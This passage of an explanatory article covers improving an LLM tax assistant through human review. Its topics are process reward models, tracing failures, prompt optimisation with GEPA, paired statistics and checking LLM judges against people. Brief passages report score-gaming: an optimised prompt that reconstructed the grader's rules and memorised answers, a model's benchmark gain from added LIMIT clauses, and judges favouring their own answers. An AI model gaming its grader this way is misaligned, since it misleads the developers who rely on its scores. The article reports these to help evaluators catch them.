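Human judges then compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The model trained on stepwise revisions had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on the plain choices. A lead of d Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 73% here. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead corresponds to win rates from 51% to 81%. A model trained only on the first and last versions of each answer reached 1612, which is not clearly worse. So most of the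 benefit seems to come from learning from a better answer, and little from splitting the revision into steps. It is unknown whether these results hold for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Labelling the steps of an argument

Reviewers can mark more in a model's written reasoning than in its answer. The 800,000 labels for individual reasoning steps that Lightman and colleagues collected in 2023 are still a common reference point for this kind of feedback. Models trained on such labels to score steps are called process reward models.

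Reviewers who label each step could reasonably disagree about the third step in the tax example, where the assistant correctly compares 11,000 with 12,000 but one of the numbers is wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows a common convention of recording only the position of the first wrong step, because the correctness of later steps can become ambiguous. This also saves the reviewer from grading those later steps.

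Even so, the labels are expensive. In a pilot for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of how well process reward models handle logical and scientific reasoning, annotators took about ten minutes per item and earned $2 for each. At those rates, labeling the 75,000 solutions in the 2023 collection would take 12,500 hours and cost $150,000. That pay works out to $12 an hour, and a tax adviser costs far more.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to label steps without human readers. The most common method, from Math-Shepherd, cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model finish it several times. The step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Yang and colleagues observe that the score still depends on the final answer, so somebody has to supply the correct one.

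That score measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, not whether the step itself is right. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight continuations per step and, in one version, counted a step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and recovers 10% of the time. At least one of the eight continuations will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step will probably pass. Now suppose a step is right, but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time. That step has a 43% chance of being marked wrong.

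The team trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested whether the models could find the first error in a solution or recognize that there was none. The score below is the harmonic mean of the success rates on solutions with and without errors, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Score at locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |
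| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 |

On the easiest set, the model trained on labels from sampled continuations scored higher than the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. It did much worse on the hardest set, where it accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. We would expect this if sampling often gives bad labels to correct steps in hard problems.

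The comparison is imperfect because the human labels covered different solutions from the other two sets. The judge was also Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and a current one would probably narrow the gap. When the researchers used the same models to pick the best of eight solutions, human labels came last, at 64.9% correct against 65.9% for sampled continuations. A majority vote among the eight did better than either, at 66.2%. These differences are tiny, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ranking reversed because picking by final answer rewards a scorer that tolerates bad reasoning when the answer happens to be right. A developer who wants to find faulty steps should test directly how well a scorer finds them.

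They also tried keeping only the solutions where the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on the location of the error. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the model trained on the remainder located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Later work has taken step labels from other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets them from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels have a firmer basis than a judge's opinion, but the method only works for mathematics that can be stated formally. For data analysis, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) had language models assign the labels, after experts had checked the error categories and added examples to the prompt. People then spot-checked 100 labels and found 86% accurate. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be from about 78% to 91%.

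None of these substitutes suits the tax assistant especially well. The assistant has no proof checker, and sampled continuations would need an answer key for every user's question. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also cites evidence that process reward models struggle outside mathematics, particularly with commonsense reasoning. The best fit is probably something like the data-analysis arrangement, with a judge labelling most steps and the adviser checking a sample.

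### Tracing a failure back to its origin

Reading forwards until something goes wrong is practical for four steps, but coding agents often take 20 to 40, many of them irrelevant. For *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers labelled thousands of traces from coding agents themselves and worked backwards through the ones that failed. The annotator starts with the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, and traces it back through the decisions that led to it. This continues until the earlier steps contain no error or the cause lies outside the agent's decisions. The annotator then gives the step where the search stopped a label such as "incorrect hypothesis" or "dependency resolution failure".

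In the tax example, the assistant gave the wrong advice because its comparison used 12,000, a figure from last year's guidance. It opened that guidance because its search query left out the year. A reviewer reading forwards might pass the query as harmless and mark the next step, where the assistant opened the wrong page. A reviewer tracing backwards from the wrong advice would reach the query, which is easier to fix.

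It is debatable whether the query was a mistake, and the annotation rules cover such cases. When a step is ambiguous, the annotator marks it as incorrect and records the ambiguity. A step that failed for an external reason, such as a network timeout, counts against the agent only if the agent could have avoided the failure. Annotators had the reference solution and could enter the agent's working environment to check.

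The queue also helped by giving each annotator every agent's attempts at the same task. The annotator had to learn the task only once and could compare different approaches to it. A tax team could similarly group questions about the same rule.

Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the traces, and their kappa for the step that started the failure was 0.73. Raw agreement would have been nearly meaningless, because two people who each marked one step at random in a 40-step trace would still agree on about 95% of the steps, since both would leave nearly all of them unmarked. If each annotator marked one step per trace, a kappa of 0.73 would mean that they picked the same step about three-quarters of the time, which is good agreement for a hard task. But the annotators had designed the study themselves, and people who had only the written guidelines might agree less often.

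Models were much less reliable at finding the faulty steps. When Li and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the plain log, the models' F1 scores were between 16% and 19%. F1 combines the share of marked steps that were faulty with the share of faulty steps found. The full CodeTracer system raised the scores to between 46% and 48%. The largest gain came from arranging the log as a tree that separates steps that only inspect from steps that change something. Current models would presumably score higher. The same arrangement might well help human reviewers, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

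The method works only when somebody already knows that a result is wrong. In coding, a failing test shows this. The tax assistant has no such test, so the adviser has to recognize the bad advice before anyone can trace it.

### Making long reasoning easier to follow

Written reasoning can also be very long, and much of it is repetition. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 on three problems. Refinement or checking made up 65% of the steps in the trace for a simple sum about selling hair clips, and 88% in the trace for a question about dates in a history passage.

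ReTrace uses a second model to divide the reasoning into four phases and summarize each one. The phases are defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. One version of the screen shows the phases as blocks and the other shows them as a timeline. In both, the reader can click through to the original text.

The researchers recruited 18 people through a university mailing list. Each reviewed all three problems, one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline. Two researchers graded the participants' summaries of the model's strategy from 0 to 2, without knowing which view each summary was based on. The median was 1.5 with either visual version and 1.0 with plain text. Participants also rated the visual versions easier, with medians of 6 out of 7 for the timeline, 5 for the blocks and 4 for plain text, which one participant compared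 to "a book without chapters".

People did not work significantly faster, perhaps because the clicking took up whatever time the summaries saved. They also did not get better at judging whether the answer was correct. With plain text, 17 of 18 were right, compared with 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement, so the study is weak evidence about whether such a screen helps people catch mistakes. Results were mixed for finding the step where the model became confident. Thirteen people identified it correctly with the blocks, 11 with plain text and eight with the timeline.

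The case for this kind of display is fairly good when a reviewer needs to understand what a model was trying to do. For a reviewer looking for errors, though, a summary adds the danger of hiding them. It might accurately report that the assistant "checked the filing threshold" but omit which year's threshold it was, so the adviser would have to open the original text to find the problem.

### Correcting one step and running the rest again

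Some tools let the reviewer correct the reasoning as well as mark it. With *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the adviser could change 12,000 to 10,000 in the assistant's reasoning, as if editing a document. The software finds the change, highlights it, trims the text before it and removes most of what follows. A language model can then tidy the result into a prompt, and the assistant answers the question again, given the edited reasoning.

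The usual alternative to editing is to point out the mistake in the chat, but the model may apologize and repeat it. On a set of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, the model solved 54.2% at the first attempt. One round of correction by chat raised the total to 65.2%, repairing about 24% of the failures, while one round of editing raised it to 74.9%, repairing about 45%. Further rounds narrowed the gap, and after four the totals were 80.4% with chat and 86.7% with editing.

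In these large tests, a program with access to the reference solutions stood in for the human corrector. The researchers compared it with students on 200 of the hardest problems that the model had failed. Within four rounds, the students got the model to the right answer on 172 of them and the program on 150, so the tests do not seem to overstate what capable people can do. But the program always knew that the answer was wrong and had a correct solution to compare it with, while a reviewer often has neither advantage. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit and build a justification around it.

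People who have to find the mistake themselves do much worse. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tested a system that divides a solution into self-contained steps and links each step to the ones it depends on. When the user comments on a faulty step, the model keeps everything before it and regenerates the rest. Eighty online participants each checked four solutions, two of them wrong, to school-level word problems. About half saw the structured steps, and the others saw ordinary reasoning.

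The structured version scored higher for ease of use (6.1 against 5.7 out of 7) and usefulness (5.8 against 5.4), but it did not improve performance. Participants with structured steps judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for the others and 50% expected from guessing. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured steps correctly recognized at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group. These gaps could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the structure helped. The most likely explanation is that making every step self-contained tripled the amount of text.

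The two studies are broadly consistent. Editing a step is an efficient way to pass on a correction, but it does not help the reviewer find the error. A tool that feels easier to use may also not make reviewers more accurate. Before buying or building a tool, a team could plant known mistakes in a few dozen traces and compare how many its reviewers catch with and without it.

Software can also choose the step itself. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialized sub-networks. The method scores each step by the probability the router gave to the sub-networks it chose, both over the whole step and near its start, minus a measure of how much that probability varied within the step. It then regenerates the solution from the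 lowest-scoring step. On three small, older models, this raised average scores by 4.5 to 4.8 points over a single attempt, without a reviewer. But the method depends on the model being less confident where it is wrong, and an assistant that has read 12,000 on an official-looking page may not be less confident about that figure.

### What written reasoning leaves out

All these methods use the written reasoning as a guide to how the model reached its answer, but it may be a poor one. Felder and colleagues note that ReTrace makes no claim about how accurately the text reflects the model's computation. The sentence that contains the mistake also may not be the one that led to the answer.

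Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much a given sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and had the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in place. To isolate the sentence's effect, they counted from the first set only the runs in which the model had replaced it with something different in meaning. The sentence mattered more when the two sets of final answers were further apart.

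Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered most. Calculations mattered less, because an earlier sentence had often already determined them. One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model started by counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, which leads to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. A reviewer who marked "5 × 4 = 20" as the faulty step would be wrong, because the multiplication is correct and the mistake is in the plan.

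The study's main analysis covered only 20 pieces of mathematical reasoning from one 14-billion-parameter model, so its ranking of sentence types may not hold for other models or subjects. The method is more widely useful because it tests what a reader would otherwise judge by impression.

A developer can test the tax assistant in a similar way. The trace records the actual search query and the page it returned, which makes it better evidence than the assistant's own account of why it chose that page. To find out whether the old guidance caused the bad advice, the developer can swap in this year's guidance and run the question 20 times. If the assistant now tells the user to file in nearly every run, the adviser marked the right step. If it still tells the user not to file, the outdated page was a mistake, but something else is also producing the wrong answer.

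## Turning reviewers' notes into changes

The tax adviser found 18 wrong answers in 100, half of which applied an outdated rule. From these counts, the developer can tell which problem is most common, but not what to change. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, an article about building products on language models, recommends treating each fix as an experiment. The developer proposes a cause, decides in advance what result would confirm it, makes a change and compares the new version with the old one.

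### A fix for each kind of failure

In the trace with the wrong threshold, the assistant's search left out the year. If the assistant answers correctly when the developer swaps in this year's page, the model can apply the rule when it has the right information. The developer could add an instruction to put the tax year in every search, label each page of guidance with its year, or make the year a required field in the search tool. The instruction takes a minute to write, but the model may sometimes ignore it, while the required field takes more work and applies every time. Deleting last year's guidance would be a mistake, because people who file late still need it.

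When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its searches, which made the results worse. According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, the team fixed this by improving the tool's description. The model reads that description along with its instructions, so changing it is almost as easy as changing a prompt.

| Kind of failure | Count | First change to try | Permanent test |
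|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | 9 | Require a tax year in every search | Code compares the threshold in the answer with the correct one |
| Arithmetic mistake | 5 | Give the assistant a calculator | Code repeats the sum |
| Ignored fact | 3 | Tell the assistant to list the user's circumstances first | A judge, since code cannot tell which facts matter |
| Other | 1 | None yet | Keep the trace and look for similar ones |

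None of these changes involves training. Developers usually leave training until last because edits to a prompt or tool take minutes, are readable by anyone, and are easy to undo. Training needs many examples and can alter behaviour that was already right. It is also a poor way to teach the assistant this year's threshold, which will be out of date next year. Training makes more sense for stable behaviour that instructions fail to produce, especially if reviewers have already marked many good and bad passages.

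Changing the instructions first is a sensible default, but it can't fix every failure. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, distinguish mistakes of format or procedure, which a better prompt can fix, from missing knowledge and output that the system cuts short. When they limited a model's output to 150 tokens, its score fell to 0.15, and none of the six approaches they tried raised it. On a set of difficult science questions, 28 rounds of automatic rewriting produced no prompt good enough to accept. Many of their other comparisons used only 20 test examples. Still, it takes little effort to check a trace for a missing page or a truncated answer before rewriting the prompt.

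### Keeping old failures as tests

Each wrong answer can also become a permanent test. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, so the adviser's 18 are nearly enough. Anthropic separates regression tests, which the system should pass almost every time, from capability tests, which should be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Its *continuous evals in ci* recommends that the team responsible for a failure in the live product write the test for it. If a later change to the agent's configuration lowers the pass rate, someone reviews the change before it goes in.

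The tests need to include cases where a rule applies and cases where it doesn't. If all nine tests for outdated rules expect this year's threshold, an assistant that always uses this year's threshold will pass them, even though it will mislead anyone filing late for last year. The developer should add some tests about late filers. Running each test several times also helps, because an assistant that answers a question correctly 75% of the time will usually pass a single run but will pass three in a row only 42% of the time.

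People disagree about whether to write tests before building a feature. Anthropic recommends it, as does *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, generally advise against it, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail and teams waste effort on imagined errors. They make an exception for known constraints. The tax assistant's threshold is a known constraint, so the developer could have tested for it from the start, but few people would have thought to test whether the assistant ignores a fact the user gave.

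### What people decide in a working loop

*Human judgment in the agent improvement loop* (Verma, 2026) follows an imaginary trading firm through the whole process. The firm's assistant turns traders' questions into database queries, which data scientists used to write by hand. LangChain published the article, and its products appear at every stage. Because the firm is invented, there are no results to judge, but the article is specific about where people are involved.

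In OpenAI's tax-drafting system, Codex proposes fixes based on corrections that accountants make repeatedly, a step that Verma leaves to developers. Together, the two examples cover most of the process of turning reviewers' notes into changes.

| Stage | What software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | Runs the assistant on each question | Which questions matter and what the right answers are |
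| Live use | Records traces and flags risky queries or frustrated users | Which risks the checks should cover |
| Review | Puts flagged traces in a queue | Whether the assistant or the grader was wrong |
| Ranking | Groups similar conversations | Which problem to fix first |
| Change | Investigates the cause and drafts a fix | Whether to accept the fix |
| Retest | Runs the new version on the tests | Which new traces to add as tests, and whether to release |

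At the review stage, Verma suggests that a very low automatic score probably means the assistant made a mistake, while a borderline score may mean the grader needs adjusting. Experts would also choose examples of the assistant's best work as a standard for later versions to match.

A person has to rank the failures because the counts don't measure how much harm each one does. Eliminating outdated rules would raise the tax assistant's accuracy from 82% to at most 91%, and eliminating arithmetic mistakes to at most 87%. But the arithmetic mistakes should be fixed first if they lead to large penalties and the outdated rules rarely change what anyone owes.

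Coding agents can do much of the work of making changes. Anthropic's engineers pasted transcripts from test runs into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and had it rewrite their internal tools. The revised tools did better than versions Anthropic's researchers had written by hand when tested on tasks kept out of this process. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in this result, but keeping some tasks back was the right way to test the tools.

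### Letting software rewrite the instructions

Automatic prompt optimization goes further by having software write, test and choose the instructions. A well-known method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed for systems that make one or more calls to a language model. For a system with a single prompt, it works like this:

1. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a way of scoring answers, and two sets of questions, one for learning and one for selection. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every selection question.
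2. GEPA picks a prompt to revise. It finds the top-scoring prompts for each selection question, removes any that another prompt beats on some questions and trails on none, and draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
3. It runs this prompt on a few learning questions and collects the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. A language model reads this material and rewrites the prompt.
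5. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same few questions. If the score improves, GEPA keeps the prompt and scores it on the full selection set. Otherwise it discards the prompt.
6. When the budget of runs is exhausted, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The second step keeps prompts that handle cases the highest-scoring prompt gets wrong. Suppose one prompt answers 85 of 100 tax questions correctly but fails on those about people who moved abroad, while another answers only 70 correctly but gets those right. Always revising the highest-scoring prompt would lose what the other does well. On four tasks, GEPA improved on the starting prompts by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the highest-scoring prompt.

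Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization, the training method from the algebra example. Across six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 using about 3,900 runs per task. The training method reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task, though it did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38 against GEPA's 32. GEPA also works on models whose weights the developer cannot change, such as GPT-4.1 mini, where it raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2.

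Later studies suggest that a simpler method can achieve much of this. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, had a model propose prompts after seeing a few random examples, scored the proposals and kept the best. This matched GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 mini with 55% fewer runs, although GEPA scored six points higher on questions that require facts from several documents. The comparison tested each method only once, so small differences mean little, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from trying several prompts and scoring them.

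Results on newer models are mixed. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tried GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It raised their mathematics scores by 5.6 and 7.6 points but did not help either model with questions about several documents. *p1* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On a varied set of questions, a prompt that helps with some may hurt others, and the effects cancel out. Mathematics problems are varied too, but much of DeepSeek's gain came from conventions that apply to many of them, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. In the tax example, GEPA would probably do better with the nine outdated rules, which may all need the same instruction, than with the three ignored facts.

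### What a fixed score leaves out

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, object that an optimizer improves a score someone has already defined, so it can reduce known failures but cannot discover new ones. Writing a prompt by hand also forces developers to work out what they want, and their standards may change as they read more outputs. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend optimization only for final improvements, once a team has good tests.

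They also suggest using automation earlier, by having a language model improve the prompt based on reviewers' open-ended notes. GEPA can do something similar, because its written feedback can include people's explanations of their ratings. An explanation such as "Used last year's threshold" gives the model more information than a score of zero.

Some evidence suggests that detailed feedback matters. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. When the feedback named each fault, such as a source that did not support the claim, the agent's score on new topics rose by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GEPA received only a single number, the score fell by 0.021. Each figure is an average of only two runs. The feedback came from automatic checks and judges, so the study did not test human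 notes directly.

Notes only partly answer the objection, because GEPA still uses the score to decide which prompts to keep. Suppose the adviser writes that an answer would alarm a nervous taxpayer, and the model rewrites the prompt to make the tone gentler. If the score measures only whether the tax advice is correct, the gentler tone won't raise it, and GEPA may discard the new prompt. The team would have to add tone to the score. Notes also cannot cover a failure that no reviewer has seen, so somebody has to keep reading new traces.

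A person should also read the prompt that the optimizer produces. Nearly half the words in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt were in sections that listed training questions with their answers. These sections did not seem to help, even on the same questions. In Yang and Li's tests with GPT-6, GEPA raised the score on a financial task from 0.70 to 0.84, but about a quarter of the gain came from a passage containing the grader's rules, which GEPA had reconstructed. Lumer and colleagues also tested a version of their winning prompt that dropped the memorized answers and kept only the general rules. It recovered about 57% of the gain on 100 new tasks, though that estimate is imprecise. They describe this version as a hand-written recipe, but the optimizer had found the rules first, so the result does not show that a person would have thought of them.

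### Telling whether a change helped

Suppose the developer makes the tax year a required field, and the adviser then reads 100 new traces and finds 89 correct answers, up from 82. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.89 × 0.11/100), or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gain runs from about −3 to +17, so the change may have had no effect. The adviser would need to read about 390 traces before the change and 390 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size.

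Asking both versions the same questions is more efficient, because neither can benefit from an easier set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance. The developer then counts how many answers the change fixed and how many it broke. The three results below would all raise accuracy from 82 to 89 out of 100, but they are not equally convincing.

| Answers fixed | Answers broken | Standard error of the gain | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the change had no effect |
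|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 2.6 points | 2% |
| 9 | 2 | 3.2 points | 7% |
| 14 | 7 | 4.5 points | 19% |

The last row should also worry the developer because seven users who would have received good advice now get bad advice. Reading those seven traces may reveal a side effect, such as sending late filers to the wrong year.

Pairing made the comparison more precise in Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test, which ran both prompts on the same 250 problems. Qwen3.8-27B solved 22 problems only with GEPA's prompt and three only with the original, a gain of 7.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.9. Using a separate set of 250 problems for each prompt would have given a standard error of about 3.

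A model can also give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation caused by which questions are in the test. When models were compared on the same questions, the variation in their answers was usually the larger source of noise, and developers can reduce it by running each question several times and averaging the results. On a 164-question programming test, comparing results question by question made differences of about 8 points detectable, and adding repeated runs lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. But repeated runs do not make the questions more representative of what users ask.

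Random variation is a particular problem if the developer retests only the 18 failures. If the old version had a 30% chance of answering each one correctly on a second attempt, it would get about five right without any change. The developer should rerun the old version too, preferably on the same day. Yang and Li saw one model's score on the same prompt fall from 87% to 65% within 48 hours, apparently because the company serving the model had changed something.

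### Keeping some questions in reserve

Another weakness of testing on the adviser's original 100 questions is that the developer used them to design the fix. A fairer test uses questions that were set aside and that nobody looked at when making or choosing the change. The developer runs both versions on these questions, and the adviser grades the answers without knowing which version produced each one.

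Reserved questions matter even more when the developer tries several changes and keeps the best, because the best score is partly due to luck. If k changes all have no real effect, Giummarra and colleagues estimate the best one's apparent gain as roughly (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k), where n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the change in score per question. With the standard error of 3.2 points from the middle row of the table, the best of ten useless prompts would appear to gain about 7 points. The formula tends to overstate this gain. In one case it gave 3.8 points, while a simulation gave a median of 2.6. Even so, luck could account for much of the tax assistant's improvement.

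Lumer and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice. GEPA's winning prompt gained 0.202 on the 24 questions used for selection but only 0.079 on 500 reserved questions. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain, 0.051 to 0.107, excludes zero. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' tests, SkillOpt, another optimizer, gained 15.6 points on its selection questions but lost 3.2 on reserved ones.

Reserved questions should also cover different material from the questions used to make the change. Lumer and colleagues kept all questions about the same source article in the same set. A tax team could similarly group questions by rule, so that a prompt cannot score well just by containing one memorized threshold. If the team keeps using scores on the reserved questions to choose changes, those questions become selection questions too, and the team needs new reserved questions.

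Reading some of the traces behind a gain is worthwhile even when the statistics look good. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, found that a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Before reporting the result, Buleandra read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model had begun routinely adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns. This discovery cast doubt on the apparent improvement.

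## Building an automatic judge and checking it against people

The tax adviser can grade 100 answers before a change and 100 after it, but nobody can read all 50,000 conversations that a busy service handles in a month. A language model acting as a judge can read and grade them all. Its verdicts are useful if they match the adviser's or differ from them in a known way. Most of the work of building a judge is therefore collecting human verdicts and comparing the judge's verdicts with them.

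### One question, pass or fail

*AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's collection of answers to common questions, advises teams to build a judge only when code cannot detect a failure and the failure persists after they have fixed the instructions. Only one of the tax assistant's three common failures, ignoring a fact the user gave, calls for a judge.

Each judge should check for one kind of failure and return pass or fail. If the developer asks whether an answer is good, the judge has to weigh accuracy against tone and length, and nobody can see how it did so. The adviser can check the verdict far more easily if the question is whether the answer accounts for every fact that affects the user's tax. Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to a five-point scale because reviewers disagree on the line between a 3 and a 4 and often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision.

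The adviser labels 100 to 200 answers for each judge. Simon Willison's link blog of 30 October 2024 summarizes Husain's advice to have one expert write a critique with every verdict. A critique such as "Fail: the user moved abroad in June, and the answer treats them as resident all year" would also make a good example for the judge's prompt. Husain and Shankar divide the labels into three sets.

| Set | Share of labels | Use |
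|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | Examples that may appear in the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | Comparing the judge with the adviser while revising the prompt |
| Test | 40–45% | One final check |

The developer reads the disagreements in the development set and rewords the prompt, perhaps dozens of times. The test set must not influence these revisions, just as the reserved questions must not influence changes to the assistant.

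Finding enough failures can be difficult. Husain and Shankar want 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the development and test sets. Ignored facts turned up in 3 of 100 random traces, so collecting the minimum of 60 failures this way would mean reading about 2,000 traces. The developer can search for likely cases, such as conversations in which the user gives a lot of detail, but should not search only among answers that the judge rejected. The test set would then leave out the failures that the judge misses, and the judge would look better than it is.

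### Giving the judge the right material

A judge can miss an obvious error if it isn't shown the document that reveals the error. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge shown only the reply found no error in any of three runs. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it reported that one of them gave a price range.

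Giving the judge the source mattered more than the choice of judge. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on one set of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge catches and the share of sound claims it passes. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Extra material can also make judges less accurate. When judges of news summaries received a correct reference summary alongside the article, they lost 82% of the precision they had gained from the article. They may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

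The tax judge needs the user's whole message and this year's guidance. If it has only the page the assistant opened, which is from last year, it will find that the advice matches that page.

### Position, length and the judge's own style

Judges also favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as position when they choose between two answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by picking the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and treat contradictions as ties, which would leave DeepSeek-V3.1 with a clear preference in fewer than half the pairs. A judge that passes or fails one answer at a time avoids this problem.

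Judges can also favour longer answers. People sometimes do too, with good reason, so developers should measure how far a judge's preference differs from people's. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than people's, and Phi-4-mini's was 2.0 points weaker. Because the bias depends on the model, developers cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount for every judge.

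A third bias is that judges favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and the order of presentation did not explain this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a simple comparison can mix this kind of bias with real differences in quality, because a strong model's answers may in fact be better.

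Husain and Shankar nevertheless allow the same model to be both assistant and judge. That seems reasonable for a narrow pass-or-fail question, because comparing the judge's verdicts with the adviser's labels will show whether it is too lenient. It is riskier when the judge must choose between the assistant and a system built on a rival model.

### Why agreement is misleading

Suppose the developer also wants to track the share of all answers that are right. The developer gives a second judge this year's guidance and has it pass or fail the advice as a whole. This question is broader, but the adviser can still answer it. If 82% of answers are right, the judge's verdicts on 10,000 conversations might look like this.

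| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7,790 | 410 | 8,200 |
| Wrong answers | 720 | 1,080 | 1,800 |
| Total | 8,510 | 1,490 | 10,000 |

The judge gives the correct verdict on 8,870 answers, or 89%, but a judge that accepted every answer would score 82%. On the narrower question about ignored facts, accepting every answer would score 97%.

Two separate rates are more informative. Sensitivity, s, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 0.95. The false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 0.40. A judge that accepts everything scores 1 on both, which shows that it is useless.

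Kappa, the measure of agreement that allows for chance, also exposes that judge, which scores 0. But kappa combines both kinds of error in one number, which also depends on the share of answers that are right. If the assistant improved until 97% of its answers were right, kappa for the judge in the table would fall from 0.59 to 0.35, even though s and a stayed the same and raw agreement rose to 94%.

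### Correcting the judge's score

The developer can use s and a to work back from the judge's score to the assistant's true accuracy. Call the true accuracy θ. The judge accepts a share s of the right answers and a share a of the wrong ones, so the total share it accepts, q, is

q = sθ + a(1 − θ) = a + (s − a)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − a) / (s − a).

With q = 0.85, s = 0.95 and a = 0.40, this is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. The judge's score of 85% was three points too high.

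Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and point out that the raw score can be too high or too low. It is correct only when θ equals a / (a + 1 − s), which is 89% for the tax judge. The raw score overstates the assistant's accuracy when θ is below that level and understates it when θ is above.

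The raw score also understates changes in accuracy. If the assistant's accuracy rises from 82% to 89%, the judge's score rises by only 0.55 times as much, or less than four points. A developer who relies on the raw scores might abandon a worthwhile fix.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because s and a are themselves estimates. If the test set contains 40 wrong answers and the judge accepts 16, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 26% to 55%. Those limits alone would put the assistant's accuracy anywhere from 75% to 85%. Lee and colleagues therefore give a formula for the variance that includes all three sources of uncertainty. With n judged answers, and m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers in the labelled set, it is

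[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)².

Judging more conversations shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more answers.
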